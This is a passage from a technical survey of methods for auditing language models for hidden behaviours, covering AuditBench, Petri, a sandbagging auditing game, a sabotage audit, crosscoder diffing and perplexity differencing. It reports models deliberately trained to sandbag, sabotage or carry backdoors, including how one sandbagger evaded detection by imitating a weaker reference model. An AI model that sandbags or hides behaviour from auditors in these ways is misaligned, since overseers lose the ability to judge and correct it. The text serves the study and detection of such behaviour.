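Part of the gap arose because the agent never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway, so the prefilled reply hardly differed from an ordinary one.

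The agent also had trouble turning evidence into a hypothesis. One model writes code that passes only the given test cases when it can't solve a programming problem. The sparse autoencoder surfaced a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The connection is obvious to someone who knows the answer, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the behaviour. Summaries of conversations with another model directly described its growing enthusiasm, which the agent misread as sycophancy.

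The judge in the tool test compares each output with a known behaviour, whereas the agent, like any real auditor, has to choose among everything a model might do. A high score on such a test means the relevant information is somewhere in the output, but an auditor might not recognise it.

### Petri's seed list as a contrast set

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduces the automated auditing tool in the table. A researcher writes short descriptions of scenarios to try, called seed instructions. An auditor model turns each seed into a conversation with the audited model, inventing any documents and tools the scenario needs, and can go back and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the conversations on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user and self-preservation.

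The seeds determine which inputs vary, and the judge's dimensions are the output measure. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 106 default seeds three times on each model. They gave the agent access to the 50 conversations, out of about 318, that scored highest for concerning and bizarre behaviour.

| Planted behaviour | Default agent | Agent with Petri conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Defers to users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
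| Withholds information when users might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

If we add the rows together, the two agents look almost equal, with 77 and 78 successes out of 128. Petri helped with deference, which plain prompting found only inconsistently. Petri's default seeds deal mostly with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and its designers did not mean them to cover every worrying behaviour.

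The seed list also changed what the agent did on its own. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as the default agent. In half of those runs, they used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the default agent almost never raised. So Petri added some contrasts and displaced others. An auditor could avoid this displacement by finishing her own questioning before reading Petri's results.

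Anthropic describes the default seeds as "examples rather than recommendations" and says that models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios, so people have to supply the ideas. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds 70 scenarios to the list, but AuditBench used the first version. A longer list helps with the Marlow habit only if someone thinks to write a scenario about competing software firms. Gaps in such lists matter in practice because Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

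Adding seeds also doesn't change the features that all Petri conversations share. Anthropic notes that many of the conversations contain clues that they are tests, such as messages dated 2024 sent to a model trained on later text. The word "curious" was 233 times as frequent in the auditor's messages as in messages from real users. These clues could lead a model that recognises tests to behave well on every seed.

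### The sandbagging game

Developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly by testing for dangerous capabilities, so a model that deliberately does badly on those tests, which is called sandbagging, is a serious problem. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game about detecting this behaviour, held at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The red team prepared five models, two that underperformed unless the input contained a hidden cue and three that were benign. It also gave some models harmless oddities, called distractors, to cause false alarms.

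Each team had three or four people. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read test transcripts, try different prompts and train probes on the models' activations. In the second phase, it had 80 more person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. It could compare each model with a trusted reference, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is much smaller than most of the audited models. It was not allowed to compare the five models with one another or to work out which original models they came from. The table gives the blue team's confidence that each model was sandbagging. An answer counted as correct if this confidence was at least 90 percent for a sandbagger or at most 50 percent for a benign model.

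| Model | What it was | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with odd phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. Flipping a coin for each model would get two and a half right on average. After the first phase, the team wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. The confidence figures are probably exaggerated, because the rules rewarded extreme answers.

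**Imitating the reference.** The red team trained Cedar, originally a 70-billion-parameter model, to reproduce the answers of a real weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The blue team used the same weaker model as its reference, so comparing the two revealed nothing suspicious. Nobody on the blue team found an example of suspicious behaviour in Cedar. When asked how many musical instruments someone owns, Cedar gave the correct answer, 11, when the cue was present. Without the cue it answered 8, after a tidy list much like the one the reference used to reach 6.

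In an earlier trial game, the red team trained one of its sandbaggers on answers from a model instructed to underperform. The sandbagger sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes, and the blue team caught it by reading transcripts. Training on the mistakes of a genuinely weak model removed this clue. Comparing answers to the same question with and without the cue would have exposed Cedar, but the blue team didn't know the cue.

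With Yew, the blue team made the opposite mistake. Yew was a copy of the reference with extra layers that did nothing. The team judged it against the greater capability they expected from a model of its apparent size, and took its failures, such as repeating commands that had already failed, as signs of sandbagging. The reference would have behaved the same way.

Prompting did not help either. The blue team tried sixteen system prompts as well as worked examples, looking for unusual improvement relative to the reference. Cedar improved less than both Yew and the reference. Benign models also improved with prompts that should have made no difference. Since each benign model responded to different prompts, the reference was a poor guide to how much improvement was normal.

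The blue team trained its probes on a contrast between two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest character and one to pretend to be a dishonest character, each followed by a true or false statement. The probes gave Cedar raised scores across many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent rise. They were arguably the best method of the first phase, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on this.

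The probes also fired on Baobab, whose distractor was to overuse double negatives and repeat the options in multiple-choice questions. The red team chose this distractor because it had seen probes react to such phrasing before. The training contrast presumably contained few sentences of this kind, so the probe did not learn to separate strange wording from dishonesty. The blue team could see which words triggered the probes but could not subtract their effect to check for a real signal. Oak had the same distractor, and its probe gave uninterpretable readings. The team tested that probe by telling Oak to underperform, and rightly ignored it when the scores didn't rise.

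Maple's false alarm came from the baseline, a small set of harmless conversations with each model that the team used to decide what counts as a high score. Maple scored above it, which raised suspicion. After the game, the researchers replaced the set with a larger and more varied one, and the difference disappeared. Taylor and colleagues point out that the baseline conversations have to resemble the test for the comparison to be fair, but the auditor also has to be sure that the model isn't deceiving her in them. If it is, the baseline rises and the deception in the test looks normal.

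In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned each audited model repeatedly on a stronger model's correct solution to a single test question. Comparing a model before and after this training doesn't require guessing the hidden cue. Cedar improved so much that the team became confident it was sandbagging. Oak sandbagged only on hacking, so training it on other tasks didn't raise its hacking score. The team had no time to train it on a hacking challenge and wrongly cleared it. Later analysis found that a single hacking demonstration would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points.

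Benign models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a difficult science test, and so did the trusted reference on part of a reasoning test. A large gain can therefore mean that the model was hiding something or that nobody had brought out its best performance before. The size of the gain is also an unreliable sign, since Oak's hidden cue raised its hacking score by only 13 points. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging by training may be easier than detecting it. The AI Security Institute's summary of the game, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, says that detection is still important because a model that sandbags might be deceptive in other ways, and that external testers often don't get the access that training requires.

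### Averages and references in a sabotage audit

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign ones. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations per audit from about 700 seeds. A researcher who runs the real audits then correctly identified all five models within two hours.

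The automated report alone identified only one saboteur. Petri's judge had flagged individual acts of sabotage by the other two, but those models' average scores were no higher than the benign models'. If 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by less than 0.1. The researcher succeeded because he read the highest-scoring conversations. Similarly, keeping the largest effect instead of the mean preserves a rare component that averaging would hide.

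The benign models were a noisy reference because they were more misaligned than Anthropic's released Claude models. Treutlein and colleagues argue that the automated auditor would have caught all the saboteurs if it had compared them with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the benign models also scored significantly worse than Sonnet 4.5, so the same comparison would have made them look suspicious.

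### How far planted behaviours resemble real ones

Researchers know which behaviour was planted, so a miss is strong evidence that a method can fail. A success is weaker evidence that it works, because the method may be detecting how the red team planted the behaviour. The large differences between document-trained and conversation-trained models in AuditBench suggest that this often happens. Sixteen runs on one model measure how reliable an agent is on that model, but they are much weaker evidence about behaviours that nobody included, and AuditBench includes only 14.

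AuditBench counts an answer only if it matches the planted behaviour, but Llama 3.3 may have had other unwanted behaviours before fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove them, so an agent could find one and get no credit.

They also found a behaviour they had caused by accident. When they checked 11,060 audit transcripts for problems other than the planted ones, about a fifth contained replies in which the model invented the user's next message. A mistake in the data for the stricter training had caused this. They fixed the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. A score based only on the planted behaviours would not have revealed the problem.

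Real hidden objectives may not look like planted ones. Each behaviour in AuditBench can be described in a sentence, and the training targeted it directly. An objective that arose gradually over a long training process might be spread more widely through the model and leave fewer traces. Taylor and colleagues think real sandbagging could be easier or harder to counter than the planted kind. A model that decides for itself to underperform might have to reason about it in writing, which would make it easier to catch than Cedar, but it might also resist fine-tuning in a way that Cedar did not. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every auditing tool on models trained in several different ways, because nobody knows which of them future models will resemble.

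## Comparisons between released models and the dispositions they share

Researchers also compare released models, in which nobody planted a behaviour for an auditor to find, so they have no known answer to check their results against. When they find a difference, they can test whether it is real, but when they find none, they can't tell whether the models are alike or the method failed.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* for comparing a model with its earlier version. They reason that fine-tuning takes far less computation than pre-training, the first stage of training, so it should change only a limited part of the model, which is easier to study than the whole. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this to reviewing a software update, where programmers read the 50 lines that changed and skip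 the rest of the million. Reading only the changes is enough if the old version was sound.

### How a crosscoder sorts features

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. To compare a base model with the chat model that a developer fine-tuned from it, researchers proceed as follows:

1. They run the same text through both models and save the activations at one layer, h_base and h_chat.
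2. A single encoder reads both sets of activations and gives each feature j one activation, f_j, which the two models share.
3. Two decoders, one per model, rebuild the activations. Feature j has a direction d_j^base in one decoder and d_j^chat in the other, and adds f_j × d_j^base to the base model's reconstruction and f_j × d_j^chat to the chat model's.
4. Training reduces the reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty, which is proportional to the sum over all features of f_j × (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖), where ‖d‖ is the length of d.

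If only the chat model uses a feature, the base decoder has no use for it and the penalty pushes d_j^base towards zero. Researchers therefore sort features by comparing the two lengths:

Δ_j = ½ × [1 + (‖d_j^chat‖ − ‖d_j^base‖) / max(‖d_j^chat‖, ‖d_j^base‖)]

Δ is 1 if the base direction has zero length, 0 if the chat direction does, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only if its Δ is at least 0.9, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if it is at most 0.1. If fine-tuning gave the Marlow model a new feature for hostility to rivals, that feature's Δ should be close to 1.

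### Features that only look exclusive

The penalty can also produce a Δ of 1 in two ways for a feature that the base model has. Minder and colleagues call the first "complete shrinkage." Suppose a concept has strength 2 in the chat model and strength 1 in the base model, and the feature's activation is 1. In a simplified version of the loss, the loss for rebuilding strength s with a direction of length r is (s − r)² + 2r, the squared error plus the penalty.

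- For the chat model this is 4 − 2r + r², which is lowest at r = 1.
- For the base model it is 1 + r², which is lowest at r = 0.

The lengths are 1 and 0, so Δ = 1 and the feature counts as chat-only, although the base model has the concept at half the strength. Without the penalty, the lengths would be 2 and 1, and Δ would be 0.75.

The second way is latent decoupling. Suppose both models represent a concept identically, with strength 3. One shared feature with directions of length 1 has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each of length 1 in its own model, have a total penalty of 3 × (0 + 1) + 3 × (1 + 0) = 6 and rebuild the activations equally well. The training loss therefore doesn't favor the single shared feature, and an auditor who gets the pair will see a concept that looks new in the chat model but is in both models.

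To catch these cases, Minder and colleagues scale a supposedly chat-only feature to best fit each model's activations. The ratio of the base model's scaling factor to the chat model's is near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for one that both models share. In the shrinkage example it is ½. They also replace the penalty with a cap on how many features can be active across a batch of texts. The cap doesn't push directions towards zero, and it discourages decoupling, which uses two of the limited places when one would be enough.

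Minder and colleagues tried both versions on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The version with the penalty labelled 3,176 features chat-only, but most of them failed the test. In the version with the cap, most chat-only features passed, including ones for a user stating something false, questions about the model's own experiences, and several kinds of refusal.

The cap can still crowd out features that exist in only one model. If one candidate feature would reduce the error by 0.6 in each model and another by 1.0 in the chat model alone, the shared feature is selected because its total reduction is 1.2. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model its own cap, which produced more chat-only features but no more genuine ones. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes the same crowding after narrow fine-tuning, which is training on a small, specialised set of examples. It reserves part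 of the dictionary for shared features and adds a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations. But it also uses contrastive pairs of texts, so the result again depends on which texts are chosen.

Even the improved crosscoder captures only part of the difference. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, replaced the part the crosscoder could rebuild with the chat model's version, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. This closed 78 percent of the gap between the two models' outputs in the first nine tokens of a reply, but only 59 percent over whole replies. Replacing the part the crosscoder could not rebuild closed slightly more of the gap over whole replies. A model that turns hostile to Marlow in its third sentence could therefore differ from its base mostly in ways the crosscoder leaves out.

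A crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an old one that the chat model uses on new occasions. With the original penalty, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, one chat-only and one base-only, that pointed in almost the same direction. In 60 percent of these pairs, the two features fired mostly on different texts. The Marlow habit could easily be an old concept used on new occasions, because any model trained on web text can already represent a hostile tone, and fine-tuning may have changed only when the tone appears.

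### Models from different developers

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended the method to models from different companies. Such models split text into tokens differently, so "1989" may be a single token in one model and "198" and "9" in another. Jiralerspong and Bricken matched token sequences that spell the same text and kept the activation at the last token of each. They trained on 100 million matched pairs, half from web pages and half from chats.

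Jiralerspong and Bricken divided the crosscoder's dictionary of 131,072 features in advance, so that 5 percent can rebuild only the first model's activations, 5 percent only the second's, and 90 percent both. A feature exclusive to one model then doesn't have to be useful to the other to be learned. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the standard crosscoder but usually raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken think auditors should accept the extra false alarms, since they can test those but can't test a feature they never see.

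The label "exclusive" is weaker evidence in this design because the researchers fix the number of exclusive features before training. Even two identical models would get about 6,500 exclusive features each. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most features labelled exclusive do not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method as a first screen.

The researchers first compared Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and the researchers picked out the ones that sounded concerning. They then steered the model by adding or subtracting the corresponding feature's direction.

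One Qwen feature tracked alignment with the narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. Amplifying the feature made it produce propaganda, and suppressing the feature made it give a more truthful answer. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it turned a balanced answer into a strong claim of American superiority, while suppressing it had no notable effect.

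They checked these two features in four ways:

- **Transfer.** They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate the feature's direction, and steered both models. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, rated how similar the results were, and both features got the highest score for exclusivity.
- **Strength.** Over 30 prompts, steering changed the political slant of the feature's own model and had almost no effect on the other.
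- **Specificity.** On prompts about other countries, the steered models still brought up the Chinese Communist Party or American superiority, so the features do not stand for propaganda or national pride in general.
- **Repetition.** The Communist Party feature appeared in all five crosscoders they trained, and the American one in four. Features for narrower narratives, such as those about Taiwan and Hong Kong, appeared in only two or three.

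The transfer score will also make a feature look exclusive if the linear map translates its direction badly. Jiralerspong and Bricken call the score a proxy and limit their claim to representations. Llama may be able to describe the party's positions accurately but lack a matching direction.

They also expected the political features, since earlier work had found that a DeepSeek model avoids topics sensitive to the party. A second comparison is better evidence that the method can find something unexpected. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature they hadn't known about that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. But someone still had to find the feature's description interesting, and a feature labelled "software companies" would probably not have made the list, even if it carried the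 hostility to Marlow.

### Comparing answers with a language model

An auditor can also ask a language model to read two models' answers and describe how they differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and had a language model list differences between each pair of answers. They then grouped similar differences and had a language model summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A uses more tables". They compared this with a feature-based method, which runs the answers through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that fire more often on one model's text.

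The two methods' hypotheses did about equally well when tested on 500 new prompts, both in how often the behaviour appeared in either answer (frequency) and in how often the hypothesis then pointed to the right model (accuracy). The language-model pipeline described behaviour more abstractly, while the feature-based method picked out details such as particular symbols.

Both methods found that the newer of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7 to 13.9 percent. Both also found the harmful advice from a Qwen model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice. The hypothesis describing this advice had an accuracy of 100 percent but a frequency of only 3.4 percent. Neither method found the hidden trait of a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman, because the model never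 stated the assumption on these prompts.

The test did not include crosscoders, so this result doesn't show that simple pipelines match them. Both methods read only the answers, so neither can detect differences that don't appear there. Kempf and colleagues add that their scoring covers only the hypotheses a method produces, not the differences it misses. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) makes such a pipeline stricter by writing hypotheses from one set of prompts, testing them on another and limiting the expected share of false discoveries to 5 percent. These steps don't address missed differences.

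### What each reference model can reveal

Even a perfect diffing tool would find no difference in a tendency that both models share, so the choice of reference matters as much as the tool. Suppose Marlow's rival audits version 5 of its chat model against three references: the checkpoint at the end of pre-training; version 4, which the company fine-tuned from the same checkpoint; and a chat model from another developer. "Yes" in the table means the reference lacks the tendency, so a comparison could reveal it if the prompts trigger it.

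| Tendency of version 5 | Pre-training checkpoint | Version 4 | Other developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility to Marlow, from new fine-tuning examples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hostility to Marlow, from fine-tuning examples also used for version 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hostility to Marlow, from the company's marketing in the pre-training text | No | No | Yes |
| Flattery, because both developers reward answers that users like | Yes | No | No |
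| Evasive answers, copied by training version 5 on the other developer's model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resisting shutdown in role-play, from fiction in everyone's web text | No | No | No |

In this table, comparing version 5 with version 4 reveals nothing that comparing it with the checkpoint misses. It would do so only if version 4's fine-tuning had removed a bad habit of the checkpoint's and version 5's had not. But the comparison with version 4 is easier to interpret because both are chat models, while many of the differences from the checkpoint are just the ones that make a model a chatbot. In Gemma, 40 percent of the chat-only features fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

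Comparing each release only with the previous one is also a poor way to detect slow changes. Suppose version 4 flatters users in 30 percent of conversations and version 5 in 32 percent. With 1,000 conversations from each, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points, so the increase would not look unusual to an auditor. If every release adds two points, flattery will have risen by 20 points after ten releases, though no single comparison looked unusual. Comparing every release with the same old one would catch this. Developers can also compare snapshots from within one training run, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

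Unlike patching, a crosscoder keeps shared features in its dictionary, so an auditor could read their descriptions. But with 90 percent of the features shared, that would mean reading almost 118,000 descriptions, which is the work diffing is meant to avoid. Minder and colleagues left the shared features largely unexplored.

### When another reference helps

A further reference adds information only if it lacks a tendency that the audited model and all the earlier references have. Suppose a share c of the audited model's tendencies comes from a source common to all developers. For each of the others, suppose that any one reference has it with probability q, independently of the rest. The share of tendencies hidden from all n references is

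c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

If c = 0.3 and q = 0.5, one reference leaves 65 percent hidden, three leave about 39 percent, and ten leave about 30 percent. Adding more references of the same kind cannot bring the figure below c.

Models from different developers may be getting more alike. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the answers of 32 models from six families to the same 10,000 prompts. Models from one family resemble each other, and the differences between families shrink over time. The paper suggests that similar training targets may be the reason but does not test this. Two models that give similar answers on average may not share a particular bad habit, but the similarity gives an auditor less reason to treat another developer's model as independent.

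Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, can pass on habits directly. The second comparison by Jiralerspong and Bricken included DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen3 base model on reasoning from its larger R1 model. They found a Communist Party feature there too, and describe this as replicating the first finding in a separate model. But the two models with the feature share a pre-trained ancestor, so the findings are not independent. If they had compared the DeepSeek model with Qwen3-8B instead of GPT-OSS-20B, the dictionary might well have classed the feature as shared.

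An auditor who suspects a particular source should therefore choose a reference model that lacks that source. For a habit that may come from the company's own marketing, almost any other developer's model will work. For one that may come from DeepSeek's answers, she needs a model that was not trained on them, and developers do not always publish their training data. Researchers can more easily test a reference model on planted behaviours, because they know which model lacks the habit.

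### Whether dangerous changes arise in fine-tuning

If dangerous tendencies came only from fine-tuning, the pre-training checkpoint would be a sufficient reference. Minder and colleagues lean towards this view, noting that fine-tuning often introduces problems such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and that reinforcement learning on long tasks could teach a model to exploit its reward and deceive. In one case that fits this view, an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Anthropic suggests that comparing it with the previous version could have flagged the change before release.

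*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models whose pre-training text differed in how it treated AI. Their rates of misaligned answers still differed after the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The rates were lowest for a model trained on filtered text and a model given extra material on well-behaved AI. Pre-training can therefore create or prevent a bad tendency before fine-tuning starts.

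The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on narrow sets of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice or risky financial advice. Every model became broadly misaligned, and the good start gave no meaningful protection. Fine-tuning can therefore create a dangerous tendency in a model that had little of it before, and comparing the model with its checkpoint from before fine-tuning is a good way to find that kind of change.

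The two results are compatible, and an auditor has to allow for both sources. Minder and colleagues themselves cite evidence that fine-tuning mostly strengthens or redirects abilities that pre-training created. A tendency may exist weakly in the checkpoint and become common after fine-tuning, in which case a crosscoder could classify its feature as shared. Comparing how often the behaviour occurs in each model would reveal the increase but subtract the part that was already there.

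To find what pre-training contributed, an auditor would need a model pre-trained on different text, as in *Alignment Pretraining*. Training a second large model would be very expensive. It would be cheaper to drop the reference model and judge the answers against a written standard, as courts do when the law specifies what a defendant should have done. For example, the hostility to Marlow would violate a rule that the assistant must treat competitors fairly, even if every model in the world shared it. An auditor would see the violation only if someone asked about Marlow.

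## Tests of different reference models on planted behaviours

With planted behaviours, researchers know what a comparison between two models should find, so they can change the reference model and see whether the score changes.

### Perplexity differencing

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens it is

exp[−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ]

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. If every token had a probability of 1/20, it is 20. Perplexity differencing looks for texts that the audited model is likely to write and the reference is not:

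1. The auditor takes about 10,000 random snippets, each three tokens long, from a general collection such as web pages or Python code.
2. She lets the audited model continue each snippet for up to 100 tokens, always with the most probable next token. The snippet can stand alone, or it can begin the assistant's reply to the message "Tell me anything."
3. She computes the perplexity of each completion under the audited model and under the reference.
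4. She sorts the completions by the reference's perplexity minus the audited model's, and reads the top of the list.

Suppose the Marlow model completes one snippet with a complaint about Marlow's software, and the complaint has a perplexity of 3 under that model and 15 under the reference, a gap of 12. A completion about gardening might have perplexities of 3 and 4, a gap of 1. Ranking completions by this gap puts the complaint at the top, although nobody asked about software.

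However, the complaint has to make up much of the text. If 5 tokens out of 100 are ten times as likely under the audited model and the rest are equally likely under both, the reference model's perplexity is only exp(5 × ln 10 / 100) ≈ 1.12 times the audited model's.

The method's developers tested it on 76 models with planted behaviours, ranging in size from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and found revealing completions for the vast majority. Some of the models had backdoors, which are behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. When the backdoor made a model repeat a fixed sentence, that sentence typically ranked first, even without the trigger. For each model, the developers counted revealing completions under the snippet collection and prompt format that worked best. An auditor wouldn't know which combination that was, so she would have to read several lists.

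On AuditBench, an agent that could read the top completions identified the planted behaviour 73 percent of the time on average, compared with 58 percent for the best of the benchmark's original tools. Its score on the document-trained models was nearly perfect. If that score was about 95 percent, the agent must have averaged about 51 percent on the conversation-trained half.

The developers then used OLMo-3-7B-Instruct as the reference instead of the original Llama model, which has 70 billion parameters. OLMo comes from a different family and is a tenth of the size, but the agent did nearly as well with it. Most planted behaviours are odd enough that any ordinary model would give the resulting text a low probability, so the reference doesn't need to be from the same family as the audited model.

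The method failed on the sandbagging models from the UK AI Security Institute's game. In one case the top completions showed the distractor, a habit of double negation, instead of the sandbagging. Random snippets rarely contain exam questions, and a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one. The method also found no clear signal in the top 100 completions for the Gemma model that assumes its user is a woman, although a few in the top 200 hinted at it. Both methods that Kempf and colleagues tested had missed the same trait. The model acts on its assumption when someone asks, for example, what to wear to a wedding, and few random snippets lead to such questions.

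Swapping the two models shows what the audited model has stopped producing. The auditor generates completions from the reference and ranks them by how much less likely they are under the audited model. The developers tried this on an AuditBench model with a secret geopolitical loyalty, and several of the top completions mentioned the USA. They present the swap as an extension, not a tested method, but it could catch omissions. If the Marlow model produced no insults about Marlow but avoided recommending it, the auditor would find no hostile text, but the reference's recommendations of Marlow would still rise to the top of the swapped list.

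### Subtracting weights and logits

Other methods compare the two models' numbers directly. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two of them on AuditBench.

**Rank-1 truncation** starts from the difference between a weight matrix after fine-tuning and the same matrix before it. Singular value decomposition rewrites this difference as a sum:

W_after − W_before = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

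Each term works like a rule that adds the direction u to the output, with strength σ, whenever the input points along v. The auditor keeps only the strongest term in each matrix, adds it to the old weights and questions the resulting model. The method's developers hoped that the strongest term would carry the planted behaviour and the weaker terms would carry the later training against confession, but they acknowledge that no theory predicts such a clean split.

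In an early test, an agent read the truncated model's answers to 15 prompts that invited confession. It identified the behaviour in 85 to 98 percent of runs on document-trained models, but only 18 to 38 percent of runs on conversation-trained ones. AuditBench suits the method because each of its models has one planted behaviour and was fine-tuned with LoRA, which restricts weight changes to a few directions. The developers also tried a model with 52 planted beliefs about what AI graders prefer. The agent could name ten behaviours, but it found none of the beliefs with one term per matrix and three with either two or three terms.

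**Adversarial decoding** exaggerates the difference between two models' next-token predictions. In its simplest form, amplification of this kind gives each token the score

ℓ_audited + α × (ℓ_audited − ℓ_reference)

where ℓ is the token's logit and α sets the strength. Suppose "popular" has a logit of 3 in both models, and "unreliable" has a logit of 1 in the Marlow model and −1 in the reference. Normally the Marlow model would say "popular". With α = 2, "popular" stays at 3, "unreliable" rises to 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and the hidden preference comes out.

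*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that this matches the performance of rank-1 truncation, and that it also works without the original model if the reference runs under a safety prompt. But if the reference were the audited model itself with a safety prompt added, the comparison could reveal only habits that the prompt changes. The Marlow model might disparage a competitor equally often with and without the prompt, and the comparison would then not reveal the hostility.

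In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) use logit differences without generating any text. They run both models on ordinary text, find the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most at each position, and count how often each token appears. On an open copy of the model with 52 planted beliefs, the most frequent tokens were related to about a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that graders prefer recipes with chocolate.

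Even with the same reference, Kocher and colleagues got different results depending on the text they used. Spanish or multilingual text brought up colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and a set of maths problems revealed a belief about writing probabilities as odds. The researchers had the list of beliefs when they made these matches. The token "math" suggests a topic but not the belief behind it, which is that graders like answers that reassure users that maths can be difficult.

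### Finding the changed features

*Delta-Crosscoder* reports success on all ten of its test models, compared with six of ten for an earlier crosscoder that also sets aside part of its dictionary for shared features. The newer design reserves 80 percent of its dictionary for features that are not shared. For each test model, the researchers tested the three non-shared features most specific to the fine-tuned model. They counted a success if steering with one of them changed the model's behaviour as expected and the texts that activated it fitted the planted behaviour.

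The researchers knew the planted behaviour, as did the judge in AuditBench's tool test, so ten out of ten doesn't show that an auditor would have recognised the right feature. They also ran a stricter comparison, in which a language model had to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning from only steered answers and top-firing texts. It scored about as well as an agent using activation differences on three of the four kinds of test model, and worse on a model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. By default, the crosscoder's training data included the fine-tuning text, which an outside auditor may not have. The researchers report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

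Steering the original model along the recovered directions often produced the planted behaviour in it too. For instance, it made the model endorse a false claim about baking temperatures. This reference model therefore already had the mechanism for the behaviour, and fine-tuning mainly made the model use it.

### Agents that question both models

All of these methods search a fixed set of texts or activations. Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team instead built an agent that writes its own prompts, sends them to two models and revises its hypotheses based on their answers. The agent has ten rounds and is instructed to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. It rarely reported a difference between identical models.

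To test the agent on known answers, the team gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction that applied only under some condition, such as to reply in French if the prompt was shorter than 30 words. The agent was better at identifying the behaviour than the condition, and it struggled when none of its 50 starting prompts met the condition. In one run where the hidden instruction was to use British spelling if the prompt contained spelling mistakes, the agent instead reported that the two copies described their own brand differently.

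The team then compared the original Gemma model with the version fine-tuned to assume its user is a woman. The agent found that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter answers, used less formatting and was less likely to identify itself as an AI. Spot checks suggested that these differences were real, but the agent never found the assumption about gender.

Google DeepMind considers this a failure of the test model, which picked up side effects that are easier to notice than the intended behaviour. That is a fair reason not to use the model as a benchmark. But an auditor faces the same difficulty with a real model, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes many things at once, and the harmless changes may be the most obvious.

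### Why planted behaviours may be too easy to find

Perplexity differencing works when a model brings up its planted behaviour without being asked, and models may do this partly because of how researchers plant behaviours. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 33 narrowly fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 random web texts, and averaged the difference between each pair's activations at each of the first five tokens. The average difference reflected the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the difference translated into tokens such as "Culinary", and adding it to the model's activations made the model reply to unrelated requests with recipes.

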